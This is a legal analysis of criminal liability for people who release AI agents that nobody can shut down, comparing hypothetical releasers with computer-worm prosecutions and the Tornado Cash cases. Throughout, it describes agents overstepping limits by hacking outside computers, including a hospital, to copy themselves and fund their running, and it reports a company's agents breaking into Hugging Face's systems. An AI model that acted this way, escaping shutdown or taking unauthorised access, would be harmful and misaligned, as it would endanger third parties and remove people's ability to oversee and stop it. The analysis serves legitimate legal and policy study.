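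- Paul orders his agent to obey the law. In his trials it broke in on only one of every hundred occasions when money ran short, and he hopes it will behave.

In each case the agent later hijacks a hospital's computers to run more copies of itself. The hospital loses its records for two days and has to send ambulances elsewhere, but no patient dies. An American court would probably reach the following results.

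| Offence | Max | Irene | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA damage provisions | Guilty | Uncertain | Not guilty |
| Reckless endangerment | Guilty if he knew lives were at risk | Guilty if she knew lives were at risk | Doubtful |
| Risking catastrophe | Possible for a large swarm | Possible for a large swarm | Doubtful |

#### The CFAA's damage provisions

The CFAA creates three offences of damaging a computer, in section 1030(a)(5) of title 18 of the US Code. Under paragraph (A), a person must knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command and, by doing so, intentionally cause damage without authorisation. Under (B), a person must intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. Paragraph (C) also requires intentional access without authorisation, and the access must cause damage and loss, but the person need not have intended or foreseen either.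 "Damage" includes any impairment of the integrity or availability of data or a system, so two days without records would count.

Max is guilty under (A). He launched the program to take over computers, and it doesn't matter that he never chose this hospital. Nor does it help him that the agent did the hacking and isn't a legal person. If someone wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself, a general federal rule treats him as having done it. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so prosecutors could charge him before the agent had broken into anything.

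Irene's case depends largely on the word "intentionally". The Senate committee that put the word into the statute in 1986 explained that the result had to be the person's conscious objective, and hacking is not Irene's objective. But judges have traditionally treated people as intending whatever they are practically certain will follow from their acts, so a court could rule either way.

Irene may be in more trouble under state law. California's hacking statute covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes something else to access it. She knew what her agent would do, and her trial records would help prove it.

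None of the three paragraphs applies to Paul, because he did not intend any access. Paragraph (B) covers people who mean to break in and are reckless about the damage they do once inside, so it does not reach someone who was merely careless, as Paul was. Zweiback's suggestion has the same problem, because a company that tests its agents recklessly does not necessarily intend them to enter anyone's computer.

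English law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the break-in exposes a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. In 2015 Parliament made it an offence to recklessly create a significant risk of serious damage through an unauthorised act on a computer, but only if the defendant knows that the act is unauthorised. Max meets that condition and Irene arguably does, but Paul does not, since he hoped there would be no such act.

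#### Reckless endangerment

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, its general endangerment offence, makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly engage in conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. The offence requires neither harm nor an intention to access a computer, so all three releasers could in principle commit it at launch.

The charge requires danger to people, however, and neither Max nor Irene set out to hurt anyone. A prosecutor would need to show they realised that an agent taking over whatever computers it could reach might take over a hospital's. That should be fairly easy if they let the agent choose its own targets. If Max had limited his agent to idle office computers and had good reason to think it would obey, the charge would probably fail, though he would still be guilty under the CFAA.

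Paul's agent will run short of money many times. If the chance of a break-in is 1% each time and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one break-in over a hundred occasions is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and over five hundred it is above 99%. Paul can point out that his agent misbehaved on only one occasion in a hundred and that most break-ins put nobody's life in danger, but he can't stop the agent after the first break-in, as an owner who kept an off switch could.

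The risk is therefore much greater than his test results suggest. Whether Paul was reckless depends on whether he realised this. Anyone who releases an agent now would find it harder to claim ignorance, because Live Science reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found agents taking unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. Some of those tests were badly configured, but many everyday tasks are too.

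Under the Code, the offence carries a maximum sentence of one year, which is light for conduct that might endanger thousands of people. The Code is only a model, and some states define the offence more narrowly. New York, for example, requires conduct that actually creates a substantial risk of serious injury, which would be harder to prove if the agent had not yet done anything.

#### Risking catastrophe

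Section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code seems closer to what people fear about self-sovereign agents. It makes causing a catastrophe a felony and recklessly creating the risk of one a misdemeanour. Pennsylvania's close copy makes both felonies. Unlike reckless endangerment, the offence can cover widespread property damage as well as danger to people.

The first problem is whether the section covers AI agents. It lists explosions, fires, floods, avalanches, collapsing buildings, poison gas and radioactive material, and ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Read literally, those last words cover a swarm of hacking agents. But courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before them. Those items are all physical forces or substances, so a defendant would argue that the section doesn't cover software.

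The second problem is scale. The Code doesn't define a catastrophe, but one hospital without its records for two days probably isn't one. If Max had released ten thousand agents with orders to seize any computer they could, the charge would be much stronger, and Irene's position would be similar, because recklessness is enough. But the prosecution would have to prove that she was aware of a risk of widespread disaster, and being nearly certain that her agent would hack somebody doesn't meet that test.

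Paul could again argue that the risk was too small. It is unsettled how small a chance of enormous harm can be and still count as substantial. A one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling a region's hospitals is arguably substantial, especially if the person taking the risk has no good reason to.

The section also contains an offence that could apply to all three after the launch. Anyone whose act causes or threatens a catastrophe must take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate it, and commits a misdemeanour by knowingly or recklessly failing to. Paul cannot shut his agent down, but he can give the police its code, its wallet addresses and his test results. If he learned that his agent was spreading through hospitals and said nothing, prosecutors could charge him with this offence. The duty only applies when the danger is already on the scale of a catastrophe, but it is one of the few existing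 duties that still apply after someone destroys the off switch.

OpenAI's position in July was closest to Paul's. It did not want its agents to attack outsiders, and it tried to contain them. Its case is worse than his because its tests required hacking and it allegedly had earlier warnings. But it kept the power to stop its agents, which Paul deliberately gave up.

### Attributing the agent's conduct to the company

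Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, has proposed changing the rule that a company can act only through human beings. As Slabe describes the proposal, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as it treats an employee's. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

This would address Raj's point that an agent's intention is hard to attribute to its maker. Slabe objects that the rule depends only on what the AI did, so a company with excellent safeguards would be in the same position as one with none. Slabe also objects that a court would need evidence of a pattern, which may be hard and expensive to assemble. The 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported might provide one, but there is no pattern when a company's agent does something terrible for the first time.

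The proposal is poorly suited to deliberate release because it depends on control. A company that runs an agent on its own servers controls it, but someone who releases an agent gives up control, and may not benefit from it either if each copy keeps its own earnings. Attribution would then apply to a company that kept an off switch but not to one that destroyed it. Legislators could avoid this by basing attribution on who controlled the agent when it was launched. They would also have to extend the rule beyond companies, since a lone artist or programmer can release an agent.

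### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe prefers a new offence modelled on British law. Since 2025, a large organisation in the United Kingdom has been guilty of a crime if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under Slabe's proposal, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the defendant company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could then escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

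Prosecutors would not have to prove what the AI or any employee was thinking. The trial would be about the company's safeguards, and the company would have to produce the evidence it holds about them. OpenAI would have to explain why it resumed testing on July 7. Slabe accepts that such offences rarely lead to convictions and expects the main benefit to be that companies take more care.

A company that deliberately released an agent that no one could shut down would struggle to use the defence, because keeping a way to stop a dangerous system is one of the most basic precautions. It might argue that it had trained the agent thoroughly and tested it for years, but it would have to persuade the court that this made an off switch unnecessary.

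The proposal also has gaps. It requires harm, so the authorities could not act when an agent was launched. It covers only a defendant who both developed and deployed a system, so it might not cover a company that published an agent for others to start, or one that started an agent somebody else had built. It is also aimed at companies, and making an individual prove her innocence when she could go to prison is much harder to defend than making a company do so when it faces a fine.

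Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, partly because AI has so many beneficial uses. Strict liability usually suits activities with narrow benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, because society loses little when they are discouraged. But that argument is about developing AI in general. Few of AI's benefits depend on making an agent that nobody can stop, so the same reasoning would support a stricter rule for deliberate release. Strict liability could still convict people who took every care, but that objection is weaker when the defendant chose to give up control.

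In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) goes further, proposing strict liability for users of agents where the risk is common knowledge, and offences for knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. He is mainly concerned with agents that hire humans online to carry out parts of a crime without telling them what the parts are for. The hired people may be innocent and the agent cannot be guilty, so there may be no one to convict unless the law holds the user or developer liable. Paul would probably be guilty under Krook's strict liability rule if courts came to regard hacking as a commonly known risk of releasing an agent.

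### Punishing the agent itself

In 2015 Swiss police seized an art project called Random Darknet Shopper. Its makers gave the program $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online black market and exhibited whatever arrived, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) reports that the authorities eventually returned the program and all its purchases except the drugs. The prosecutor accepted that possessing the Ecstasy was a reasonable way to spark public debate. That outcome may not protect an artist who releases a swarm of agents, because the shopper had a weekly budget and owners who could stop it, and it hurt nobody.

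Abbott and Sarch use the story to ask whether the law could punish an AI system directly. They focus on what they call "Hard AI Crimes", where a machine has in effect committed a crime and no identifiable person is to blame. They argue that punishing the machine would be coherent. The law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own, and a conviction could express society's condemnation and deter the people who build such systems. But they reject the idea because it would require radical changes to the law, might confuse people about what AI systems are, and could lead to demands that AI systems have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with wider civil liability.

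Their conclusion applies even more strongly to self-sovereign agents. The punishments they consider include reprogramming an AI system or turning it off, and a court could do neither to an agent that nobody can stop. If the authorities found a way to shut it down, they would have little need to convict it first. Deliberate release is also not usually a hard AI crime in their sense, because a person chose to launch the agent, even if existing offences don't always apply to that person.

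### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 stops defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy for the harm. An opinion article in Common Dreams notes that they can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else for part of it.

The complaint that Bot Mutiny quotes is an early test of the law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company had broken California's hacking statute by knowingly causing access to Hugging Face's computers. The statute is part of the state's penal code, but LASST is relying on it in a civil case about unfair business practices. LASST is seeking a court order against further break-ins, not damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

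LASST may lose for reasons unrelated to AI. It has to show that it was injured itself, and for this it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. It must also prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and AB 316 doesn't help with that.

If a hospital in California sued Paul, he would have to argue that he could not have foreseen the break-in. Calo expects that argument to get weaker for every defendant after the OpenAI break-in, since proving that such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". AB 316 might not apply to someone who only sent the agent money, because it is not clear that a donor has developed, modified or used the agent. The law also does not apply in criminal cases, where Paul could still tell a jury that the agent's decision was its own.

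## Computer worms and the crime of making harmful software

Since the 1980s, people have been releasing programs that they could not recall. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and once it has spread, its author usually cannot stop it. Worms are the closest precedent for releasing a self-sovereign agent. An American jury convicted Robert Morris for releasing a worm, but Onel de Guzman, whose worm did far more damage in 2000, went free because the Philippines had no law against what he had done.

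### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988 Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell. He released a worm to show how poor the security of computer networks was. The Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), describes four ways the worm could get into a computer: exploiting a bug in an email program, exploiting a bug in a program that gave out information about users, using a feature that let people move between trusted machines without a password, and guessing passwords.

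Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without slowing computers down. He knew that several copies on one machine could make it crash, so he had the worm check whether each computer already had a copy and skip any that reported having one. But a programmer could protect a computer by making it falsely report a copy. To get round this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one.

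Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. To stop other people from killing the worm, he had programmed it to install another copy after every seventh yes, so a computer that answered yes 70 times would pick up ten extra copies. Each copy then checked other machines. Morris had expected copies to disappear when people switched their computers off, typically every week or two, but the copies piled up much faster than that and crashed the computers.

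He released it on November 2 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. It affected about 6,000 computers, some of them at military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

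The judge sentenced Morris to three years of probation, with no prison time, and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service and pay a $10,050 fine plus the cost of his supervision.

### What Morris had to intend

The CFAA then punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage and a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, and he had not intended any damage.

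The judges found the wording unclear and looked at the law's history. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. Congress rewrote the law in 1986 and put "intentionally" before the access only. The court concluded that the government had to prove that Morris meant to get into the computers, but not that he meant to harm them.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, since he had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court disagreed because he had exploited a hole in the email program rather than using it to send email, and had designed the worm to enter machines on which he had no account.

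The ruling would help to convict Max, who ordered his agent to take over other people's computers. It would help much less against Paul, who told his to obey the law, or Nora, who told hers only to keep running. Morris clearly intended to break in, because he had written the four methods into his program. Nora's agent contains no such list and runs on a general language model that can hack computers or translate documents, depending on what seems useful at the time. A prosecutor who read her code would learn very little about whether she meant it to break in anywhere.

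### The offence that Congress dropped

After Morris was convicted and the Supreme Court refused to hear his case, *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated*, a law review survey, argued that American federal and state laws were still not specific enough to deal with malicious software.

In 1994 Congress replaced the provision used against Morris with two offences of transmitting a harmful program. One required an intention to cause damage, while the other required only that the person knowingly transmitted a program "with reckless disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that it would cause damage. A prosecutor did not have to prove that the defendant had meant to break into a computer. The reckless offence carried a maximum sentence of one year, according to the text in *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill* (1994).

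This offence lasted about two years, and a 1996 U.S. Senate report lists it among the passages to be deleted. Congress replaced it with the present damage offences, which do not apply to Paul because he intended neither damage nor access. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that employees with permission to use a computer would be liable only for damage they intended, while outside hackers would be liable for all the damage they caused, since "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". Paul is neither an insider nor a hacker, so that reasoning does not explain why he should escape liability.

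The 1994 wording would have made the case against Paul much stronger, but not certain to succeed. It applied only if the owner of the receiving computer had not authorised the transmission of the program's "harmful component". The first computer to receive Paul's agent was a rented server whose owner had agreed to run it, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the agent's later arrival on the hospital's machines was part of the transmission Paul caused. The prosecutor would also have difficulty identifying the harmful component, because the same model does the agent's legitimate work and its hacking.

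Congress could revive the offence and fix both problems by making it cover anyone who knowingly starts a program and consciously disregards a substantial risk that the program will damage other people's computers. A one-year maximum sentence would be low for a release that disabled many hospitals.

### ILOVEYOU

On May 4, 2000, people in Asia, and then in Europe and the United States, began receiving emails with the subject line ILOVEYOU. Opening the attachment, which looked like a love letter, started a worm that destroyed files and sent itself to every address in the victim's address book. The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001) put the damage at about $10 billion.

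Internet companies traced the worm to a telephone line in the apartment of de Guzman, a former computer student in the Philippines. His college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that, like the worm, stole internet passwords. CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* reported that investigators spent more than a month looking for a law to charge him under.

They settled on charges of theft and of violating a 1998 law against misusing "access devices" such as credit cards, which carried up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules* reported that a senior justice department official had already decided that this law did not cover computer crime. Prosecutors dropped all the charges in August, saying there was also too little evidence of theft.

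By then the country had a law against hacking, including the introduction of viruses. *Republic Act No. 8792* (2000), approved on June 14, set a prison term of six months to three years. It came about six weeks after the worm, so the rule against retroactive punishment kept prosecutors from using it. In September, investigators asked the justice department to revive the charges, according to The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man*, and they were still pursuing de Guzman without success a year after the outbreak. In 2020 he admitted to releasing the worm. Slashdot's *20 Years Later, Creator of World's First Major Computer Virus Located* quotes a BBC report in which he said he had only wanted passwords so that he could get online without paying, and was surprised when the worm reached Europe and America.

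Whether each man could be punished depended much more on when he released his worm than on how much harm he did. The US Congress had passed the provision used against Morris two years before his worm, while the Philippine Congress was still debating its law when de Guzman's worm appeared.

The first person to release a self-sovereign agent would be less likely than de Guzman to escape prosecution, because far more countries now have laws against hacking. Max could expect to be prosecuted in most of them. But if Nora's agent does its damage in a way that she neither ordered nor foresaw, officials may have to search for an offence that fits, as they did with de Guzman. The Philippine justice department refused to stretch a credit card law to cover his case, which suggests that they might not find one.

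Passing a law after the first case worked fairly well for worms, because engineers could clean up each one and the new law applied to the next author. It would work less well for agents if nobody could undo the first release. A careful releaser could also launch her agent from wherever the law was weakest, because countries generally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries.

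The Philippines has since gone further than the United States in one respect. Its Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 punishes the "intentional or reckless" damaging of data without right, and also reckless interference with the working of a computer. Neither offence requires proof that the defendant meant to break in, which would be the main obstacle for American federal prosecutors. If Paul's agent disabled a hospital in Manila, prosecutors there would still have to show that he caused the damage and knew of the risk.

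### Making and supplying the tools

The laws used or considered in these cases mostly apply once a program has got into a computer or done damage, but tool offences can apply earlier.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, requires member countries to criminalise making, selling, distributing or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, interception, or interference with data or computer systems (reprinted in Council of Europe, *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025). The person must also intend somebody to use the program for one of those crimes. Countries can opt out of most of this requirement.

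The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* says they considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove a program had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every program, since guilt would then depend entirely on what the person intended. They expected "primarily" to exclude most programs with both lawful and criminal uses.

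British law has no such limit on the kind of program. Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act through the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, and the current text, in *Computer misuse offences*, applies to "any article", including any program or data. It creates offences with different mental elements:

- Making, adapting or supplying an article is a crime if the person intends it to be used to commit a hacking offence or help someone commit one.
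- Supplying an article is also a crime if the person merely believes that it is likely to be used in this way.
- Obtaining an article is a crime if the person intends to use it for hacking or to pass it on for that purpose.

The maximum sentence is two years, far less than the maximum for the worst hacking. Section 3ZA of the same Act, which Parliament added in 2015, carries up to life imprisonment in the most serious cases, according to the text reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal.

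Max would be guilty under section 3A as soon as he finished making his agent, because he intended it to hack. The law is stricter about giving away a dangerous agent than about releasing one, as Irene's case shows. She expected her agent to hack but did not want it to. If she gave a copy to a stranger, believing that it would probably hack somebody, she would be guilty of supplying it. Launching it herself would not obviously count as supplying it to anyone, so the prosecution would have to prove that she intended the hacking, which is much harder than proving that she thought it likely.

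#### Security research

Researchers who look for weaknesses in computer systems write and share the same programs that criminals use. Article 6 expressly protects them by excluding programs made or distributed for purposes such as "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Section 3A has no such exception. A British researcher is protected only by her lack of criminal intent, and the section's wording covers her if she publishes a tool that she believes criminals are also likely to use.

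Morris could have called his worm research, since he released it to expose bad security. Article 6 would not easily have excused him, because nobody had authorised him to test their computers. The same would be true of an artist who released a swarm of hacking agents to warn the public about AI. The tests at OpenAI are harder to classify, because OpenAI could authorise its agents to attack its own machines, but only Hugging Face could authorise an attack on Hugging Face's.

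### A crime aimed at AI models

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence that applies to AI models made to produce sexual images of children. The Act received royal assent on April 29, 2026, but its official text still marks section 72 as prospective, meaning that it is not yet in force.

The section makes it a crime to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images, or to possess or supply one. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so model weights and websites count. The maximum sentence is five years. Company directors and managers are also guilty if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

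The prosecution does not have to show that anyone used the model to produce an image. The section also does not mention intention, although a court might read some guilty knowledge into the part about making a model. People accused of possessing or supplying such a model have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. This puts much of the burden of proof on the defendant, unlike the tool offences for hacking.

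Parliament protected research by naming who may do it. The law provides defences for people investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that ministers can also permit other organisations to possess these models for purposes such as testing what they can do. A university laboratory that built one without permission, even for good reasons, would take a serious legal risk.

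Two other features of the offence could be useful in a law about self-sovereign agents. It applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad, so they could not avoid it by moving to a country with weaker laws. And an internet company that unknowingly stores one of these models for a user avoids liability only if it promptly removes the model or disables access to it after finding out. A similar rule for agents would require a cloud company to shut down any copy it knew it was hosting.

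### Wording that would cover an agent with honest work

A worm exists to spread, so a court can usually tell what it is for by examining it. A self-sovereign agent might spend nearly all its time translating documents and break into a computer once a year. That makes it hard to apply any offence that depends on a program's main purpose. Even Max's agent might fall outside Article 6, because it hacks only when it runs short of money. A prosecutor could reply that Max's hacking instructions are a separate program designed for crime, but that argument wouldn't work against Paul, who gave no such instructions.

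Section 3A avoids this problem by covering any article, but guilt under it depends on what the maker intends or the supplier believes. Paul hopes that his agent will obey the law. If he publishes the code instead of launching it, he could be guilty because he was careful enough to work out how quickly a small chance of hacking on each occasion adds up, whereas a publisher who never thought about it would not be.

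An offence based on recklessness, such as the American one of 1994 or the Philippine one of 2012, deals better with agents that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The legitimate uses would matter only as a possible justification for the risk. But both laws require damage or interference, so the police could not use them at launch unless they could charge an attempt, which generally requires intention.

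A legislature could act sooner by following the British law on image generators and defining the forbidden thing by the feature that makes it dangerous. For self-sovereign agents, that feature is resistance to shutdown. The legislature could criminalize making or adapting an AI agent to run without anyone being able to stop it. Nora, Paul, Irene and Max would all be guilty under such a law, whatever work their agents did.

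The comparison is weak in one respect, because the images those models are made to produce are already illegal, whereas an agent that keeps running and translates documents does nothing illegal by running. A ban on such an agent would have to be justified by what it might do later, which makes the ban closer to an endangerment offence than to a ban on lock picks. The ban would also need a narrow definition, because many simple programs on blockchains cannot be switched off, and some are useful and harmless. Lawmakers could limit the offence to agents that can also obtain their own money and copy themselves, two of the abilities in Qu and colleagues' definition. In the United States, a ban on publishing code would also face the objection that code can be protected speech.

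A ban on making such agents would also affect safety laboratories that build self-copying agents to study them. The law could exempt authorised testing, as Article 6 does, or require a permit. Banning only their release would be simpler, because tests on a closed network are not releases and laboratories would need no exemption.

An offence that covers only releasing an agent would leave out people who build one for somebody else to launch. A separate offence could cover anyone who supplies an agent believing the recipient is likely to release it, but this might frighten developers of ordinary agent software, who know some user will eventually remove the off switch. Lawmakers could avoid this by also requiring proof that the supplier designed or adapted the agent to resist being shut down.

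## Tornado Cash and the prosecution of software nobody can switch off

The makers of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, deliberately gave up control of it in a public ceremony, whereas Morris and de Guzman lost control of their worms because of how worms spread. Criminals used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. A Dutch court convicted one of the makers, Alexey Pertsev, in 2024, and an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, in 2025. Neither case is finished, but they show how courts may treat someone who launches software and then says he cannot stop it.

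### How Tornado Cash works

Anyone can read the record of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, so a person who learns which wallet is yours can follow your money. Tornado Cash hides the link between the wallet money comes from and the wallet it goes to. A user deposits 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret note. Whoever holds the note can later withdraw the same amount to a different wallet. The program checks a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the person withdrawing has a valid note without revealing which deposit it belongs to. The American judge Don Willett explains in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) that the privacy depends on how many people use the pool, because if only one person does, anybody can match her withdrawal to her deposit.

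The pools are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. Pertsev, Storm and a third founder, Roman Semenov, launched Tornado Cash in August 2019 and at first could change the pools' code. In May 2020, during what they called a trusted setup ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, they set the operator address, which identified who could alter the pools, to zero. Nobody has a key to that address, so nobody has since been able to change, pause or remove the pools.

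The founders kept working on other parts of Tornado Cash. They improved the website through which most people reached the pools and hosted it on a network of scattered computers, which made it very hard to take down. They also wrote software for relayers, outsiders who pay the blockchain's transaction fee for a user and deduct it from the withdrawal, so that the fee payment can't be traced to the user. In December 2020 they created a token, TORN, whose holders can vote on new features but not on the pools.

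Giving up control has also hurt honest users. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, told people to take their money out of Tornado Cash because the cryptography behind its proofs is no longer secure. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026) put the ether in the pools at about $444 million, and one of the foundation's researchers warned that a single forged proof might drain it. Tornado Cash's makers cannot repair the pools, whereas a repair to Railgun, a similar service, can be approved by vote within seven days.

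### The conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Dutch police arrested Pertsev, a Russian living in Amstelveen, in August 2022. On May 14, 2024, the Court of East Brabant (2024) convicted him of habitual money laundering and sentenced him to the 64 months in prison that prosecutors had requested. The charge covered 535,809 ether from 36 hacks, worth about $1.2 billion. According to *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, a summary by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), he also forfeited his Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency.

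Pertsev's lawyers argued that Tornado Cash was a neutral tool and that users who misused it were responsible for any laundering. The judges disagreed, finding that the software itself concealed where criminal money came from, which Dutch law forbids. Tornado Cash never controlled the money, but this form of the offence does not require control.

The judges then held the founders responsible for what the software did. The defence said Pertsev had no influence over contracts that ran by themselves. The judges replied that the contracts' properties came from "conscious choices by the designers". They wrote that he should have built a way to act against abuse if he had wanted one.

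For the mental element, the court relied on conditional intent, which means consciously accepting a significant chance that something will happen. Dutch law treats this as a form of intention. The judges had plenty of evidence:

- An international body that sets standards against money laundering had warned about mixers, as such services are known, since 2014.
- Nearly 30% of all the ether deposited in Tornado Cash came from hacks.
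- The founders had discussed one enormous theft in a chat before the thieves began sending the ether through the pools.
- Police and victims had asked for help, and the founders had drafted a standard reply that they could do nothing.

Pertsev pointed to two safeguards. One let users prove where their money had come from, but criminals could choose not to use it. The other blocked wallets on a sanctions list from using the website, but Pertsev admitted he had known beforehand that hackers could get around it. The judges also rejected his belief in privacy as an excuse, writing that acting from an ideology does not exempt anyone from the law.

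Conditional intent could make Dutch law stricter than the CFAA for people who release agents. Irene, who expected her agent to hack but did not want it to, would probably have conditional intent. Paul might still avoid liability, because Dutch law distinguishes between someone who accepts a risk and someone who sees it but trusts that it will not happen. Paul ordered his agent to obey the law and would say he trusted it to do so.

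The judgment's weakest claim is that Tornado Cash was inherently intended for criminals. By the court's own figures, about 70% of the ether had no known link to a hack, though some of it may have come from other crimes. Willett describes lawful users, including a man who wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the money to him. The conviction does not depend on that claim, because conditional intent requires only that Pertsev accepted a significant chance of laundering.

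Pertsev appealed within two days, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024) reported. He left detention in early 2025 to work on the appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), an account of a panel discussion published by the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for such developers, says the appeal court had still not set a hearing date and the moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027.

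His appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects that the court treated a tool as a criminal. She told the panel that nobody storms a car maker's office because a robber got away in one of its cars. She also asked whether someone who cannot change code must answer "in eternity" for what other people do with it.

The car comparison is not very convincing. A mixer's only function is to hide where money came from, which is exactly what a launderer needs, whereas a getaway driver uses a car for transport, as nearly every driver does. Thieves also accounted for almost a third of Tornado Cash's business, and few car makers learn anything like that about their own customers. De Boer's question about eternity is harder to answer, because the pools still work and the court's reasoning gives no obvious point at which responsibility would end.

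Pertsev's lawyers are also challenging the evidence. In *Pertsev Appeal* (2025), L0la L33tz relays an observer's account of a preliminary hearing at which the defence questioned whether hackers had used the website. The prosecution's figures on website use came from a single relayer over one week and covered only 123 records. Website use matters because the website was the main part of the system that the founders could still change.

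### The trial of Roman Storm

American prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate sanctions on North Korean hackers. On August 6, 2025, after a four-week trial in New York, the jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that the jurors could not agree on the other two charges.

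The word "unlicensed" is misleading here, because prosecutors dropped their claim that Storm had failed to register his business. They did so after Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, issued a memo in April 2025 changing the Justice Department's policy on cryptocurrency. CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* summarises the memo as saying that the department is "not a digital assets regulator" and would not target mixers for what their users do. Prosecutors kept the claim that Storm had moved money he knew came from crime, which the same statute also forbids.

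That claim depended heavily on what Storm did after the ceremony. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that the founders had paid for essential infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. Storm carried on even after the FBI publicly blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group for a theft whose proceeds were passing through the pools.

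The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and Storm is trying to overturn it. In September 2025 he asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all three charges. Blockworks' *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial* describes a 103-page memorandum in which he argued that the government was criminalising open-source code and violating his right to free speech. Prosecutors replied that they had proved he built and controlled Tornado Cash, according to Cryptonewz (2025).

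In April 2026 Storm's lawyers told the judge about a new Supreme Court decision that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. Prosecutors answered that Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance" to Cox's (Inner City Press, 2026). Cox's case was a civil copyright suit over ordinary internet access, so it does not settle a criminal case about a service built to hide where money comes from. But it helps toolmakers in general, because it shows that the Court is reluctant to blame a provider for what its customers do.

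Prosecutors want to retry Storm on the two undecided charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. Failla first set the retrial for October 2026, then in late August moved it to April 26, 2027. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported that she had still not decided whether to acquit him.

An acquittal is possible. In November 2026 another judge in the same court acquitted two brothers after their jury had also failed to agree. Prosecutors had accused them of taking about $25 million by exploiting software used with Ethereum. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that the prosecution had not proved a false statement, which fraud requires, and that the judge would not let it treat breaking the "spirit" of a system as fraud. Anyone charged under an old statute with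 releasing an AI agent could expect some judges to read the statute just as strictly.

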